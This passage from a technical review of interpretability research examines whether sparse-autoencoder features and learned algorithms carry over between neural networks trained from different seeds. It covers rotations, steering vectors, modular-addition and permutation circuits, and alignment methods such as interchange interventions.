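For example, an SAE with four features pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can perfectly reconstruct any vector in a two-dimensional residual stream. If the reference run writes (3, 0) for nouns and (0, 3) for verbs, and the second run does the reverse, the first feature fires on nouns in the reference run and on verbs in the second, but EV is 1 in both.

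Real SAEs are less flexible than this, as the negative scores before rotation show. They learn roughly the average of the activations and how much they vary in each direction. To test how much this alone could raise the score, McCann gave the bracket networks' SAEs random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors contain no brackets or features, yet they scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The rotated activations scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so at most a few hundredths of that score can reflect anything beyond the mean and covariance.

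*Features of SAEs are universal* uses the noise result to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails. The result matters more for the rotated transfer, because it shows that a score of 0.98 is easy to get. McCann reports no noise baseline for Pythia.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a further problem in language models. A few coordinates of the residual stream take huge values on certain tokens, so most of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. This component accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of three larger Pythia models. Only two Gemma models, at 70 and 78 per cent, had lower shares than a Pythia-70m trained on deduplicated data, so the Pythia-70m's share was above 78 per cent.

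If an SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, nearly all its error lies elsewhere. With w₁ as the direction's share of the variance, the fraction left unexplained in all other directions is about

(1 − EV) / (1 − w₁)

If the dominant direction holds 93 per cent of the variance (w₁ = 0.93), an SAE that captured only that direction would have an EV of 0.93. An SAE that captured it and reached an EV of 0.95 would still leave 0.05/0.07, or 71 per cent, of the remaining variance unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with an EV of 0.9996 that left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The rotated Pythia scores of 0.85 to 0.99 could therefore come largely from aligning one direction. Removing that direction from both runs before computing EV would show how much it contributes to the scores.

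A stricter test is whether each rotated activation is closest to its own counterpart in the other model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applied this test to language models trained separately on different languages. A sentence's activation in one model was closest to that of its translation in the other 0.2 per cent of the time before alignment and 88.7 per cent of the time after one Procrustes rotation. Two maps more flexible than the rotation had a smaller squared error but retrieved fewer translations, so a smaller error does not guarantee better matches.

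McCann ran a comparable test on features, encoding both runs' activations with the same SAE and correlating each feature's strength in one run with its strength in the other across tokens.

| Networks | Average correlation before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket runs with shared matrices | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70m runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rotation clearly helps, so the runs have something in common token by token. But a correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's strength in one run accounts for only 19 per cent of the variance in its strength in the other. The share of Pythia features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15 to 51 per cent, depending on the site. These numbers are hard to reconcile with McCann's description of the remaining mismatch as a small, second-order effect.

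The same SAE encoded both runs, so differences between SAEs cannot explain the mismatch. The encoder's thresholds might explain part of it. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a small error in the rotated activation can switch it off. Keeping the decoder fixed and retraining only the encoder on the second run would show how many features return.

### A separate rotation at every site

A rotation that leaves a transformer's function unchanged has to be the same at every layer, so Theus and colleagues fit a single matrix for the whole residual stream when they match weights. McCann instead fits a separate rotation for each site and each pair of runs. For Pythia, this makes 56 rotations, each with 130,816 free parameters.

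If the second run were a rotated copy of the first, all seven rotations for a pair would agree in every direction the activations use. Fitting R at one layer and applying it at the others would be an easy way to test this, but McCann does not report this test.

The bracket runs with shared matrices suggest that it would fail there. These matrices probably fix every direction of the stream, so no rotation other than the identity preserves the runs' function. The SAE transfers perfectly without rotation at the first site, because the activations are identical, but at every later site the unrotated transfer fails and a large rotation repairs it. The fitted rotations therefore can't be the symmetry that the rotation account relies on.

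A more likely explanation is that each run computes similar intermediate results but represents them along different directions. Two runs might flag a mismatched bracket along different directions, while both read depth through shared output weights. A rotation fitted at that site can align those directions. This would still be useful for carrying features over, but it is a weaker relationship than one network being a rotated copy of the other. The explanation also fits the low correlations between runs in component effects, which no rotation can explain.

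### Comparing checkpoints of one run

McCann also compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same run. For the reference bracket run, the checkpoints were from steps 30,000 and 58,000. The SAE already scored 0.90 to 0.95 on the other checkpoint without rotation, and 0.98 to 0.999 with it.

The fitted rotations in this comparison expose a problem with measuring how large a rotation is. McCann uses the distance from the identity matrix I, which is the rotation that moves nothing. For a stream of width d,

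‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

For a random rotation, the trace tr(R), the sum of R's diagonal entries, is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d), or 11.3 for a width of 64. At the network's input, the rotation between the two checkpoints had a distance of 10.4, close to that of a random rotation. But the SAE transferred well there without any rotation, so the coordinates that matter had barely moved.

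The activations at the input span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, because the data contain only nine kinds of token and the position information takes up six dimensions. In the other 49, the Procrustes fit has no data to match, so the rotation it gives there is arbitrary. A matrix that left 15 dimensions alone and rotated the other 49 at random would have a distance of 9.9. A large distance can therefore come almost entirely from directions that the network doesn't use.

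For Pythia-70m, McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run at layer 3. Rotating the activations raised EV from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.907 for the SAE on its own checkpoint. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the 32 found between seeds. In 512 dimensions, almost every rotation is about 32 away from the identity, so those within 16.81 make up a vanishingly small share of all possible rotations, not about half the volume, as McCann interprets the result. An angle is more informative than the distance. The average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version, tr(R)/d, is 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees.

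*Features of SAEs are universal* calls this the most dubious part of the work, because the evidence for it comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

### Whether the rotations are uniformly random

McCann's boldest claim is that the rotations between runs follow the Haar distribution, under which every rotation is equally likely. *Features of SAEs are universal* asks readers to examine this claim in particular. For Pythia, there are three pieces of evidence:

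- The average distance from the identity is 31.99, and √(2 × 512) is 32.00.
- The eigenvalues of a rotation record the angles by which it turns different planes. The angles of the fitted rotations are spread evenly around the circle, as they would be for random rotations.
- The nearest permutation matrix is 29.6 away, about as far as it would be from a random rotation.

The first two tests are weak evidence, because a permutation of the coordinates would pass both. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace is about 1 and its distance from the identity is about 31.97. If the permutation is a single cycle through all 512 coordinates, its eigenvalue angles are evenly spaced, 0.7 degrees apart. Only the third test rules out a permutation, and it still leaves many other kinds of structure possible.

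The statistical test of the angles is also unreliable. McCann used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found p-values of about 1.000 for all 56 rotations. Valid p-values would vary widely between 0 and 1 if the claim were true. With these sample sizes, independent angles would typically give a gap of about 0.04, but the observed gaps were between 0.007 and 0.010. The angles of a single rotation are not independent because they repel each other, which spaces them more evenly than chance would. McCann tested each rotation separately to deal with this, but that doesn't remove the dependence within each rotation. The right comparison is with the gaps that simulated random rotations produce.

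The fitted rotations may well be close to uniformly random because of the random starting weights alone. Suppose the optimiser treats all directions alike and the starting weights come from a normal distribution with no preferred direction. Rotating the starting weights by Q then rotates everything the run later computes, so the activations A_N and A_N Q are equally likely outcomes of training. If the best fit for A_N is R, the best fit for A_N Q is QᵀR. Since this is true for every Q, every fitted rotation is equally likely.

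This argument doesn't depend on what the two runs have learned, so it would apply equally to two networks with no features in common. The result is only approximate for Pythia, because Adam and LayerNorm treat some directions differently, but one should still expect a uniform distribution of rotations by default. Such a distribution is evidence that runs start from unrelated coordinates, but it doesn't show whether their features correspond.

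Theus and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern by matching weights instead of activations. Their rotation's eigenvalue angles were approximately uniform, and they describe weight matching as introducing "largely arbitrary rotations or reflections".

### The conflict over decoder directions

One of McCann's results contradicts the claim that the rotations between runs are random. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a counterpart in the other run's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Best matches averaged between 0.91 and 0.93.

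Random rotation should make such matches practically impossible. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The best match among 4,096 random directions typically has a similarity of roughly 0.16, about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. Even the threshold of 0.5 is more than 11 standard deviations above zero.

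An SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, so rotating the activations affects both. If a run's activations change from x to xQ, the equivalent SAE has the encoder QᵀW_enc and the decoder W_dec Q. When Q is random, the new decoder directions match the old ones no better than chance. This counts against McCann's suggestion that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

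The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights. Their decoders would then agree before training, and many directions might still agree afterward only because they had not moved far. Features that never fire would hardly move at all. Paulo and Belrose (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They concluded that another group's successful matches between layers probably depended on this.

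McCann does not say whether the SAEs started from the same weights. They plausibly stayed near their starting weights, because there was little training data. McCann used 256 sequences of 256 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs, or only 16 tokens per feature, although training may have repeated them many times. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for their SAEs.

In the bracket networks, agreement could also come from the shared output matrices, which hold some directions in place, and not only from a shared start. The Pythia runs share no trained weights, so the conflict is sharpest there. Retraining the second run's SAE from new starting weights would help to resolve it, as would comparing the decoders again after applying R. If the runs share features up to a random rotation, the best matches should have a similarity of about 0.16 before applying R and a much higher one afterward.

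### Steering vectors moved without rotation

A steering vector changes a network's behaviour when added to the residual stream. McCann computed each one as a difference of means, averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. Steering with a vector v replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. A vector that worked in other runs would be good evidence for a shared feature, because steering tests how a direction affects the network's behaviour and not only how well an SAE reconstructs it.

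McCann took three vectors from the reference bracket run and added them, unrotated, to the four runs that share its embedding and output matrices. The depth vector worked about equally well in all of them. A vector that suppresses the network's memory of an earlier error needed about four times the dose. A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had no effect at a dose of 0.5 in its own run, but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

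McCann built vectors in Pythia for sentiment, a choice between names, and the size of numbers, using 20 sentences for each side of each contrast. At layer 3, each vector affected other runs 1.8 to 10 times as strongly as it affected the run it came from.

The measurements don't show a reversal, although McCann calls this kind of transfer "inverted" and *Features of SAEs are universal* describes it as steering the opposite way. The effect on Pythia is measured as a KL divergence, which is never negative and shows only how far the output moved. A ratio of 10 therefore means that the vector changed the other run's output ten times as much, and it could have pushed the sentiment up, down or not at all. The closing-bracket result doesn't show a reversal either, because the effect it reports is zero and so has no direction.

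A random rotation would make the vector almost perpendicular to the matching direction in the new run, with a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. Adding the vector would then be like adding a random one, so random rotation does not predict a reversal either. Comparing the large disturbances with those caused by random vectors of the same length would show whether they have anything to do with sentiment or numbers.

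The obvious next step is to rotate each vector with the fitted R before adding it. *Features of SAEs are universal* recommends this and predicts that it will help. McCann's paper calls the prediction qualitatively confirmed, but its only evidence is that the unrotated vectors failed, which would also happen if no rotation could help. Neither paper reports a result for a rotated vector. A convincing test would show that the rotated sentiment vector makes the second run's text more positive, about as well as a vector built from that run's own activations does.

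### How much SAEs differ on a single network

Researchers can train a separate SAE on each run and match the features afterwards, instead of reusing one SAE. The SAE seed then becomes another source of differences, so they need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds differ.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAEs' starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. An earlier post from EleutherAI reported 53 per cent for the same layer, number of features and threshold. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was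 30 per cent.

Training more SAEs still finds new features. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of each one's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

If separately trained SAEs on two runs share 40 per cent of their features after rotation, the runs may be as similar as this method can show. The overlap is also higher for SAEs that penalise the total strength of their features (an L1 penalty), as McCann's do, than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90 per cent of features matched between small L1 SAEs. McCann's 99 per cent is therefore not far above the best results for a single network, but it comes from different networks in unaligned coordinates.

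Features that fail to match one to one may still lie in a similar subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few features were near this average. Many reappeared in almost all of the SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The directions in this smaller group varied from SAE to SAE but lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace.

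Two SAEs can describe the same three-dimensional subspace with directions that don't match. One might use (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, and the study's threshold for a match is 0.7. A description of such features would transfer better between runs if it named the subspace rather than the individual directions.

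Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the recurring features matter more. Deleting a random sample of them reduced EV and harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite. They ranked features by how much removing each one raises the loss, and in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE. In the five most affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly picked features would have had no match on average, depending on the model.

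The two findings are compatible because they concern different features. Delisle and Tan's effect involves only about 1 per cent of an SAE's features, the ones that together reconstruct the dominant direction. An SAE can build a large value such as (10, 0) from a single feature along (1, 0), or from features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and nothing in a TopK SAE favors the first, so each training seed gives a different set of features. Removing one of these features does a lot of damage because it breaks the cancellation. Random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues contain few of them.

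This is a problem for circuit transfer because researchers often choose which features to study by removing them one at a time. Delisle and Tan avoid it by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training the SAE on what is left and adding the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, excluding features that partly align with that direction from the ranking worked nearly as well. With both methods, the share of all features that recur stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

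### Training one dictionary on several networks

A joint dictionary removes the need to match features after training. Researchers train one SAE on several networks at once, so that feature 12 is meant to be the same feature in each. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each language model its own encoder and decoder but uses a common list of features. For each input, the method adds up each feature's strengths across all the models and keeps the features with the highest totals. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activation from the selected features, using the model's own strengths and directions.

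Each model has its own decoder, which learns the feature's direction in that model, so the activations don't need to be rotated. The separate encoders and decoders can also handle differences that are not rotations. The weakness is that the method forces the same features to fire in every model, so a feature might combine a French-text direction in one model with an unrelated direction in another. *SharedSAE* partly addresses this by using only one randomly chosen model to select the features in half of the training steps. To test for shared features, a researcher could select features using each model separately on the same text and count how often the selections match.

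Joint dictionaries also depend on the training seed. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, another kind of joint dictionary, on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Only 3 to 4 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred when they changed the seed. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this to 83 to 93 per cent.

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from single layers to whole circuits. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. They train these jointly across all layers of two large vision models, then prune the features down to the circuit each model uses to recognise a class such as "rabbit". The features shared by both circuits, typically a few hundred, alone kept 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds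 of other features were available to both models but were used in only one model's circuit.

Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second model further. The work on rotated steering vectors lacks this kind of intervention. The transfer experiments compared different vision models, so they don't measure how much two models of the same design share when trained from different seeds. Training the same joint transcoders on two such models would show whether features used by only one circuit become rarer when only the seed changes.

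## Comparing runs by the algorithm they implement

Networks from two training runs can implement the same algorithm even if their weights, attention heads and feature directions differ. Small networks trained on arithmetic are especially well suited to studying this, because researchers fully understand the mathematics of the task and can test every possible input. Researchers have still disagreed about which algorithms these networks implement and about when two algorithms count as the same.

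### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, adding 3 and 5 gives 1. A network can do this by placing the numbers on a circle, with x at an angle of k × 360x/7 degrees, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Each candidate answer c gets the score

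cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Suppose run A uses frequency 1 and run B uses frequency 2. Run A places 3 at 154 degrees and 5 at 257. These add up to 411 degrees, or 51 after a full turn, which is where run A places 1. Run B places 3 at 309 degrees and 5 at 154. These add up to 463, or 103 after a full turn, which is where run B places 1. The scores for 3 + 5 are:

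| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (frequency 1) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Run B (frequency 2) | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| A network with both | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Both runs output 1, but the next-highest answers are 0 and 2 in run A and 4 and 5 in run B, so noise would tend to cause different mistakes in the two runs. With a single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 above the next-highest answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this imprecision as a weakness of using one circle, and notes that trained networks do the addition on several circles at once. Using both frequencies together increases the gap to 1.60.

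Run B treats every number x exactly as run A treats 2x, so the two computations differ only in how they arrange the numbers. However, no rotation can turn run A's activations into run B's, because rotation preserves distances and the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on run A's circle but 3 and 4 on run B's. Other linear maps also fail, since the best linear prediction of run B's points from run A's explains none of their variance.

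### Clocks and pizzas

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a dispute arose over this task. Nanda and colleagues had found the procedure above, which became known as the clock, in small transformers that each used three to eight frequencies. Zhong and colleagues then reported a different solution, the pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Training settings affected which solution a network learned, and some networks contained both.

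The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them (or directly opposite), so doubling its angle gives the sum of their angles. For 3 and 5 in run A, the halfway direction is about 206 degrees, and doubling the unrounded angle gives about 411. The pizza algorithm's weakness is that the average is short when the points are nearly opposite. The average of 0 and 3 has a length of 0.22 on run A's circle, compared with 1 for two identical points. On run B's circle its length is 0.90, so a second frequency can make up for the weakness of the first.

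McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets share.

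Because 7 is prime, it has no exact cosets of this kind. Each frequency picks out an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. In the table, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both sets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron is active only on an approximate coset if its weights follow a wave of a single frequency. They checked this assumption in networks of several designs and depths, with many seeds and moduli. They also prove how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

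m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of 113, six frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.6 with 90 per cent probability. There are 56 frequencies to choose from, and more than 32 million ways to choose six. If the six were picked at random in each of two runs, the runs would share fewer than one frequency on average. The abstract algorithm therefore predicts roughly how many frequencies a new run will use, but not which ones.

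Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and deny that the clock and the pizza are distinct circuits. They studied all the neurons in each learned representation as a group. Across hundreds of circuits, the two designs associated with clocks and pizzas produced representations with equivalent shapes. The apparent difference came from interpreting neurons and weights one at a time.

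### Combining permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, focusing on the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

Their account generalises the clock. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every operation a, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

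1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Their main network used two representations. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and deleting the rest did not change the loss. Deleting the standard representation's product from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

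Across 50 seeds, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most learned two, usually the same two as the main network, and none learned the representation with 6 × 6 matrices. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which all runs share one family of solutions.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, but disagreed about which family of algorithms the networks implement. Except in the even-or-odd case, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, almost every neuron responded to cosets, such as all the reorderings that move object 1 to position 5. The neuron adds one number for the left reordering to one for the right, and the two cancel (4 and −4, for instance) exactly when the combined reordering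 belongs to the coset. If the neuron fires, the network can rule out that coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the networks. When they reversed the sign of one input's numbers, so that these no longer cancelled the other input's, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed the signs for both inputs. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron fires whenever the two numbers fail to cancel, whichever is larger. This reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict.

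Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the same neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to one ordered pair of them.

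This explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, whereas the other needs at least ten vectors and so at least 10² = 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also used their account to guarantee a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network that follows the account exactly, calculated how far the real network's outputs could be from its outputs, and counted the inputs on which this difference was too small to change the answer. Of 100 networks trained from different random seeds, this method guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 and gave no guarantee for about half. The coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network. The researchers found that 45 of the networks departed from the new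 account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The more exact description therefore fit only about half of the networks, although the two looser ones fit all of them.

Passing an intervention test turned out to be weak evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm. Wu and colleagues applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the effects were in the same direction as those Stander and colleagues had reported.

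### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

All of these studies had to propose an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation that nobody has written down. They call this interpretive equivalence, and define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so their method, Congruity, samples some:

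1. Find the components of each network that do not contribute to the task, and alter them to make variants. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's variants are at least as close to each other as to the second network's. The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions.
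3. Do the same with the roles of the networks reversed.
4. Repeat for n rounds and count the number of times s that the answer was yes.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, the answer is yes about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If a network's variants are always closest to each other, s is 2n and the score is 0. The score can also be 1, misleadingly, when one network's variants differ from each other much more than the other's do, because the answer may then always be yes for one network and always no for the other.

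Sun and Toneva tested the method on the networks they had made from six programs for detecting permutations. Networks made from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count.

Sun and Toneva's case studies on language models used the name task (indirect-object identification). Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one. That can hold only for a broad description, since different seeds of the smaller model need different numbers of heads for the task. The method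 also used the published circuits to choose which components to alter, so it still depended on circuit discovery.

Another case study compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token and labelling parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected this, because predicting these tokens depends mainly on syntax.

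They also prove bounds that connect activations to interpretations. Let r be the distance between the networks' activations, and D the distance between the two interpretations, measured between their sets of implementations. Under the conditions of their theorems,

(r − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ r + e + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω

The term e combines the difference between the two networks' outputs with the error in relating each layer's activations linearly to the output. L measures how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from activations.

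The lower bound means that sufficiently different activations rule out equivalence, but under the upper bound similar activations establish it only when the κ terms are small. A loose interpretation such as "adds with a modulus of 7" has many dissimilar implementations, so its κ is large and the upper bound is weak. The linear distance also limits which runs can count as equivalent. Congruity would probably treat runs A and B as different, because no linear map connects their circles.

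### Exchanging activity between networks

Another way to compare networks is to move activity between them and see whether they still work. This builds on the interchange intervention, which He and colleagues used to transplant the outputs of heads between prompts. To test an algorithm, the researcher instead chooses one of its variables, such as a running count, and swaps only the directions that are supposed to hold it. Let Q be a rotation that collects these directions into a block of coordinates, and D a diagonal matrix with ones for that block and zeros elsewhere. The new activation is

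[target × Q(I − D) + source × QD] Qᵀ

For example, suppose a network stores a count in the sum of two coordinates. The target activation is (4, 2) and the source activation is (1, 1). The new activation takes its sum, 2, from the source and keeps the target's difference, also 2, which gives (2, 0). If the network uses this count, it should behave as though it had counted the items in the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

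Model stitching maps one network's activity at some layer into a second network, whose remaining layers finish the computation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, explains why stitching can succeed too easily. The map can draw on information that the first network carries but never uses. It also replaces everything at that layer of the second network, so it needs only one workable activation for each output, or two in total if the second network answers yes or no.

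Model Alignment Search (MAS) gives each network its own matrix, which is a rotation apart from an overall scale. The matrices put the relevant activity of all the networks into shared coordinates. To move activity from network j into network i, MAS computes

[target × Qᵢ(I − Dᵢ) + source × QⱼDⱼ] Qᵢ⁻¹

and leaves the rest of the target's activity in place. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, which encourages the matrices to keep unused activity out of the shared part. The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction. Comparing five networks takes five matrices, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes 20.

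Grant tested MAS on recurrent networks that receive a series of items and then must produce the same number of responses. Activity transferred well between networks with different seeds, at both the input embeddings and the hidden state, even though representational similarity analysis, a method similar to CKA, had given the embeddings a low score. The hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer were fairly similar by such measures, but activity did not transfer between them. The transformer recounts the items at every step, so changing its activity at one step doesn't change a stored count.

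In the recurrent networks, stitching worked almost perfectly even when the map passed only two dimensions, whereas MAS needed about four. This suggests that MAS is the stricter test, although the experiments used only a few seeds. Grant also cautions that MAS does not guarantee the swaps exclude all irrelevant activity.

### When the map does the computation

Rotations may be too limited, since a network could store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. But allowing non-linear maps can make alignment trivial. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some non-linear map aligns the two so that every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts.

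The theorem assumes that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the later layers output it. The theorem also assumes that there are countably many inputs, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

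The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained Pythia models on the name task. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then answers with the other one. With a flexible map, randomly initialised models at all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached perfect accuracy under intervention.

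The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. The accuracy of a linear map instead rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues repeated part of this on five seeds of Pythia-410m. Three seeds aligned perfectly with the algorithm. Seed 4 never learned the task. Seed 3 learned it, but they could not align it with the algorithm, even with a flexible map. They blame poor training of the map, since they had not tuned the settings much. If the theorem's assumptions hold for seed 3, a perfect map exists and training failed to find it. A researcher who judged seeds by how well they aligned might have wrongly concluded that seed 3 uses a different mechanism.

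### Restricting the map

One reply is to restrict the map and check it against networks that cannot be using the algorithm, though every restriction assumes something about how networks store information.

| Allowed map | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Select neurons without mixing them | Each variable has its own neurons | Missing a variable spread over many neurons |
| Rotate, then select coordinates | Each variable has its own directions | Missing a variable stored non-linearly |
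| Any flexible, invertible function | Almost none | Finding an algorithm that the network doesn't use |

Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence that rotations can distinguish algorithms. They trained small networks to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, where P, Q and R each state that two vectors are equal. A network can work out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, or it can work out "P or R" and combine the result with Q. When they trained a network to use the first method, a linear map gave perfect accuracy for that method and about 75 per cent for the second. When they trained a network to use the second method, a linear map gave perfect accuracy for that method and about 65 per cent for the first. With a flexible map, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks.

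This test favoured linear maps, however, because training had forced the networks to store each variable in its own neurons. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps in networks trained without this constraint. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may learn part of the task itself.

Testing the map on new material is another safeguard. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the training and test sentences shared names. When they used separate names, the flexible map failed on the untrained Pythia-410m but still aligned the trained model perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well on the trained model. The flexible map's earlier success on untrained models therefore seems to have depended on memorising names.

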